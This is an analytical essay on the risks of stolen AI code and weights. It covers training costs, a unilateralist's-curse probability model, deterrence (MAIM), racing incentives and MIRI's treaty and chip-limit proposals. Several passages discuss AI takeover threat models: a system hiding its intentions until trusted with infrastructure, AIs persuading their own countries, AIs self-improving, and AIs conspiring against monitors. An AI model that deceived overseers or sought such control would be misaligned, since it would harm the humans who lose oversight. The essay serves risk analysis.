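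For a hobbyist, these months matter only if the new model can do something dangerous that the best free model cannot. If the free model already gives enough help, or neither model does, stealing the new one gains the hobbyist nothing. If only the new model gives enough help, its stolen weights provide an ability that stolen code could not, because a hobbyist can afford one server but not a training run. The same ability will probably be free within a year unless open-weight developers fall behind, stop publishing, or manage to leave it out of their models.

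A state that already has strong laboratories gains less from stealing any one model. China's own models are only months behind the leading ones, and its companies can study a stolen model to close part of the gap. The exception is a model that can do much of the work of AI research, because a state with many chips could use it to improve its own models and keep those improvements after the stolen copy was out of date.

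The difference between stealing code and stealing weights is greatest for a poor state under sanctions. The 500 smuggled B300 servers that North Korea might afford would take years to complete the Grok-sized training run. But each server has 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, based on Supermicro's listed 288 gigabytes per chip, so together they could run at least 500 copies of a stolen trillion-parameter model from the day they were installed. North Korea could instead download and run an open-weight model, so the theft would again give it an advantage of only months.

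Stolen weights would be worth much more if one project made the kind of private breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind. No open-weight model would then be close, and a thief might have the only other copy until independent projects caught up, which Yudkowsky guessed would take about a year. The three French corporations in his scenario would not have to pay for training runs. Each could run a hundred copies for $5.5 million a month, if it could find 800 chips to rent.

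## Whether a few capable thieves are enough

A high price stops most thieves, but if a single uncontrolled system can kill everyone, one thief who can pay is enough. Several states could afford to train a leading model from stolen code, and so could large companies that a state chose to help. In Yudkowsky's scenario, China and Russia leave their copies alone, but France gives its copy to three companies, which run it. Yudkowsky thought that even if the first three groups with AGI held back, the fourth would go ahead.

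### How the risk grows with each holder

Suppose *n* holders can afford to run the code, and each does so with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one runs it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that each holder runs it | 3 holders | 10 holders | 30 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
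| 20% | 49% | 89% | over 99% |

A hobbyist who has the code but cannot pay for training does not count as a holder here. If cost reduces the number of holders from thirty to three, the risk that at least one of them runs the code falls by about half when each has a 20% chance of running it, and by almost nine tenths when each has a 1% chance. The cost barrier therefore removes a larger share of the risk when the few who can pay are careful.

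A holder can also create new holders by passing on the code. If the three intelligence services decided independently, each with a 20% chance of going ahead, the risk would be 49%. Once France hands its copy to three companies, five holders are deciding and the risk is 67%. The risk also grows over time. If three holders each have a 5% chance of running the code every year, the risk reaches 79% after ten years, the same as for thirty holders in one year, and falling costs would add holders in the meantime.

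None of the holders has to be reckless or malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to people who all want what is best for everyone but judge it imperfectly. Each person estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action is therefore taken if even the most optimistic person's estimate is positive. In the paper's example, the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so each person wrongly acts about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

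In the same model, clear evidence of danger would reduce the risk. If the true value were −2, each person would wrongly act only 2.3% of the time, and it would take thirty people to reach a 50% chance that at least one did. Yudkowsky expected that the evidence would not convince many of the people who mattered. He thought that several existing developers would happily build an unaligned AGI because it seemed exciting or profitable and they did not expect it to destroy the world.

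### Why the holders may not decide independently

The holders would see much the same evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that the danger is obvious, and each holder has a 2% chance of running the code if it is and a 38% chance if it isn't. The average is still 20%, but the risk that at least one of three holders runs the code falls from 49% to 41%, and for thirty holders it falls from over 99% to 73%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the case where everybody underestimates the danger.

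In 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that national security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it was as bad as "full nuclear launch", though he was not sure this could work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats instead. It describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states hold back from trying to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) because rivals would sabotage the attempt. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says this sabotage could include cyberattacks on data centres and even military strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training needs.

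A state does not have to believe that AI could escape control to join in threats against anyone who runs the code, since fear of a rival's power is reason enough. If such threats cut each holder's chance of running the code from 20% to 5%, the chance that at least one of three holders acting independently runs it would fall from 49% to 14%.

But nobody can sabotage a project they have not noticed. The guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM depends on states being able to observe each other's progress, which is harder than its proponents admit. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. That is a good reason to expect states to want to intervene, but they would still have to find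 the project, and even a satellite image of the right data centre would not show whose code it was running.

The cost of training makes thieves of code easier to deter, which the original argument did not mention. A training run on 160,000 chips gives other governments months to notice it and a large target to attack. A thief who steals a trained model's weights can run it on eight rented chips, which gives them neither, so deterrence works much better against theft of code than against theft of weights.

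Fear can also make holders more likely to run the code. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might make an enormous explosion possible, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. A state with stolen AI code might reason as he did if it knew that two rivals had copies. If that raised each holder's chance of running the code from 20% to 40%, the chance that at least one of the three would run it would be 78%.

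### Would running it be a catastrophe?

All these figures give the chance that somebody runs the code. That equals the chance of disaster only if running the code always leads to disaster, and the commenter who compared a superhuman AI with Russia doubted that it would. He accepted that a system might win by hiding its intentions until people trusted it with important infrastructure, but he expected military officials to worry about that. He also expected other countries to step in before any one country's AI became too powerful, as they do when Iran or North Korea works on nuclear weapons. He added that the system would depend on people for electricity and hardware until it could look after itself.

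Another participant replied that this overestimates how well people unite against a common threat. The Spanish conquerors of Mexico were outnumbered and fought each other during the conquest, yet they won with the help of native allies who far outnumbered them. Similarly, each country's AI might persuade its own people that the other countries' systems were worse. The commenter thought the Spanish case was unusual because the two sides had been isolated, which had let one get far ahead in technology. The other participant then pointed to India, which the British took over after more than a century of trade. Neither case involves a conqueror that its opponents could switch off, but both make it hard to assume that the side with more people and resources will win.

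Another reply was that a slightly superhuman system would not stay that way, because it could improve itself and then invent molecular machines that no army could resist. Yudkowsky does expect that a superintelligence could build such machines. The commenter answered that a system as good as a hundred human experts might not speed up research very much, and that it could not expand far without a lot of specialised hardware. Chips would therefore limit the AI as well as the thief, because a system running on a thief's few thousand chips would have less room to grow than one running on a developer's million.

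He also thought people might run several AIs with different goals to watch one another, as dictators use rival security services to prevent coups. He did not encourage this, because conflict among the AIs might cause vast suffering. He added that AIs nobody can trust might conspire, and that a country in an arms race might do without rival forces because they make an army less effective. He expected people to lose control eventually, but through the gradual interaction of many systems rather than a sudden takeover by one.

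The reader mentioned earlier, who doubted that a group simply has AGI or lacks it, also responded to Yudkowsky's later exchange with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. The reader suggested that if partly aligned systems came first, each generation might make the next a little safer, until the process was moving quickly in a good direction. The reader did not think this was the most likely outcome, and accepted that the simple division between having AGI and lacking it might turn out to be right, but objected that Yudkowsky's account ruled out the gradual path.

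Yudkowsky's own remarks partly answer the objection. He said in the chat that systems might stay at interesting levels short of superintelligence for a while, but that it was unclear whether this would help. He argued that an AI weak enough for people to check its work safely would also be too weak to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. If anything less than superintelligence could stop them, he told Ngo, people could already do it. This claim seems too strong. Moderately capable systems could find security flaws or help inspectors track chips, and these measures might reduce the number of holders even if none were decisive alone.

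Extra holders matter less if running the stolen system might not be catastrophic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is both capable of taking over and inclined to do so. If each holder has a 20% chance of running it, three holders create about a 5% risk of catastrophe and thirty create about a 10% risk. More holders cannot raise the risk above 10%, because they all have the same system, which is either deadly or not. The risk can exceed 10% if some holders have more chips or better methods and turn the code into something more powerful.

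### Rushing to use a lead

The fear of theft can be dangerous even if no thief succeeds. Yudkowsky worried that the original developer, expecting an arms race as soon as others had the code, would push its system too far too early. He thought aligning an AGI would take some minimum amount of time even with a lucky breakthrough, so a developer that expected to lose its lead within months might feel it had to act before the alignment work was done.

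The pressure to rush for fear of stolen code depends on how long the lead would last without a theft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A Chinese laboratory that stole the leader's code, took three months to convert it and spent another three on training would therefore save no time. Fear of stolen code is a weak reason to rush when rivals are this close behind, but a stronger one if a project has the two-year lead Yudkowsky hoped for, or if a thief might take the weights and start using them within days.

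Better security against theft could encourage companies and countries to race to build AGI. *Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from being first, so only philanthropists would pay to build AGI. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build it could dominate the rest, so everybody would have a strong reason to race. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $20 billion a year until a rival copies it. The developer would expect to lose $5 billion if it thought a rival would copy the model after three months, but to make $10 billion if it thought that would take a year.

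*Hot Take* also mentions that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, which is the best evidence against its own argument that weak security discourages investment in AGI. The cost of using stolen code may explain the investment. A thief still has to pay for chips and cannot easily sell a stolen model to the victim's customers where courts would block the sale, so investors can expect to make money even if they think a foreign government will get a copy.

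The argument works better for governments, which care more about power over rivals than about sales. Good security would make winning more valuable to the leader and losing worse for everyone else, so all of them would have more reason to hurry. A government that could no longer steal the leading system might also become more willing to sabotage it. But a careful developer needs security to slow down safely, because every month it spends on testing gives thieves another month to take the system and run it without the tests. For that developer, security seems worth having even if it makes others hurry. It is also worth having if the main danger is misuse, which *Hot Take* explicitly excludes.

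### Secrecy and treaties

In 2021 Yudkowsky mainly advised laboratories to keep secrets from their own staff. Researchers earn status and better pay by publishing, so he wanted DeepMind to let them work in small closed groups, share nothing with the rest of the company, and still get raises and promotions. But he expected even the best measures to delay the next competitor by a couple of years at most, which would be useful only if somebody solved alignment in that time.

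One participant in the chat suggested chips that would run a program only after checking a mathematical proof that it was safe. A thief with such chips could not simply make a stolen system more powerful. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knew what theorem to prove. Mathematicians can prove facts about the arithmetic inside a neural network, but those facts do not establish whether the network will try to harm people.

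By 2025 his institute, MIRI, was proposing a treaty. Scher and colleagues there want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and check how they are used. The coalition would also restrict research toward superintelligence and, if necessary, disrupt projects outside the agreement. They estimate that a pause by the United States and China without wider enforcement would last only a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

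These limits are low compared with the runs a state might want to repeat. The Grok-sized run is 500 times larger than the treaty would allow. At October's price of $2.74 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.9 million, and one of 10²² costs about $19,000. A hobbyist with $10,000 could therefore train without permission, but one who spent $500,000 on a single run would need approval. The limits would apply whether or not the code was stolen, so inspectors would not have to trace its origin.

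Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They also warn that verification could leak sensitive information, which would work against the treaty's aim of stopping dangerous systems from spreading.

### Eight chips

The best-known limit is much smaller. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, would make it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They propose this in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They offer eight as an example, not a calculated safe level, and would rather set the limit too low than too high. Nine of the chips would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

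Eight H100s at the efficiency assumed earlier would reach the treaty's monitoring threshold after about five weeks and its ban threshold after about ten years. The Grok-sized run would take nearly 5,000 years on the same chips. But eight H100s can hold a compressed copy of a trillion-parameter model, so the limit would stop an individual from training a leading model with stolen code but not from running one with stolen weights.

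In 2021 Yudkowsky did not expect governments to control chips. He had written fiction about a world that made powerful computers only at a single hidden base, and said that Earth was never going to do that. Yet his example of an act drastic enough to stop every other AI project was melting all the world's GPUs, the type of chip used to train most AI models. He stressed that this was an illustration and not his plan.

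He and Soares now come close to conceding that computing power is the barrier governments can control. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the same supplement, says that governments could probably find and monitor every relevant data centre as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. They could also control the supply of chips, because very few companies can make advanced ones and a single Dutch company makes one of the machines needed to produce them. Replacing that supply chain would probably take more than a decade.

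They do not accept that price alone would stop a determined state. In their plan, high cost helps by making a project too big to hide, and governments then have to stop it. They also expect this advantage to disappear as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and the reduction holds for smaller runs, a run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's Grok-sized run in under six years. At sixtyfold a year, it would take about a year and a half.

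For this reason they also want to ban research on better methods. They estimate that only hundreds or low thousands of people have the skills to make such advances, and expect most, but not all, of them to obey the law. However, a ban could keep stolen code valuable for longer. At present, published methods soon catch up with it. If publication stopped, a copy stolen before the ban could stay ahead of anything available to the public for many years.
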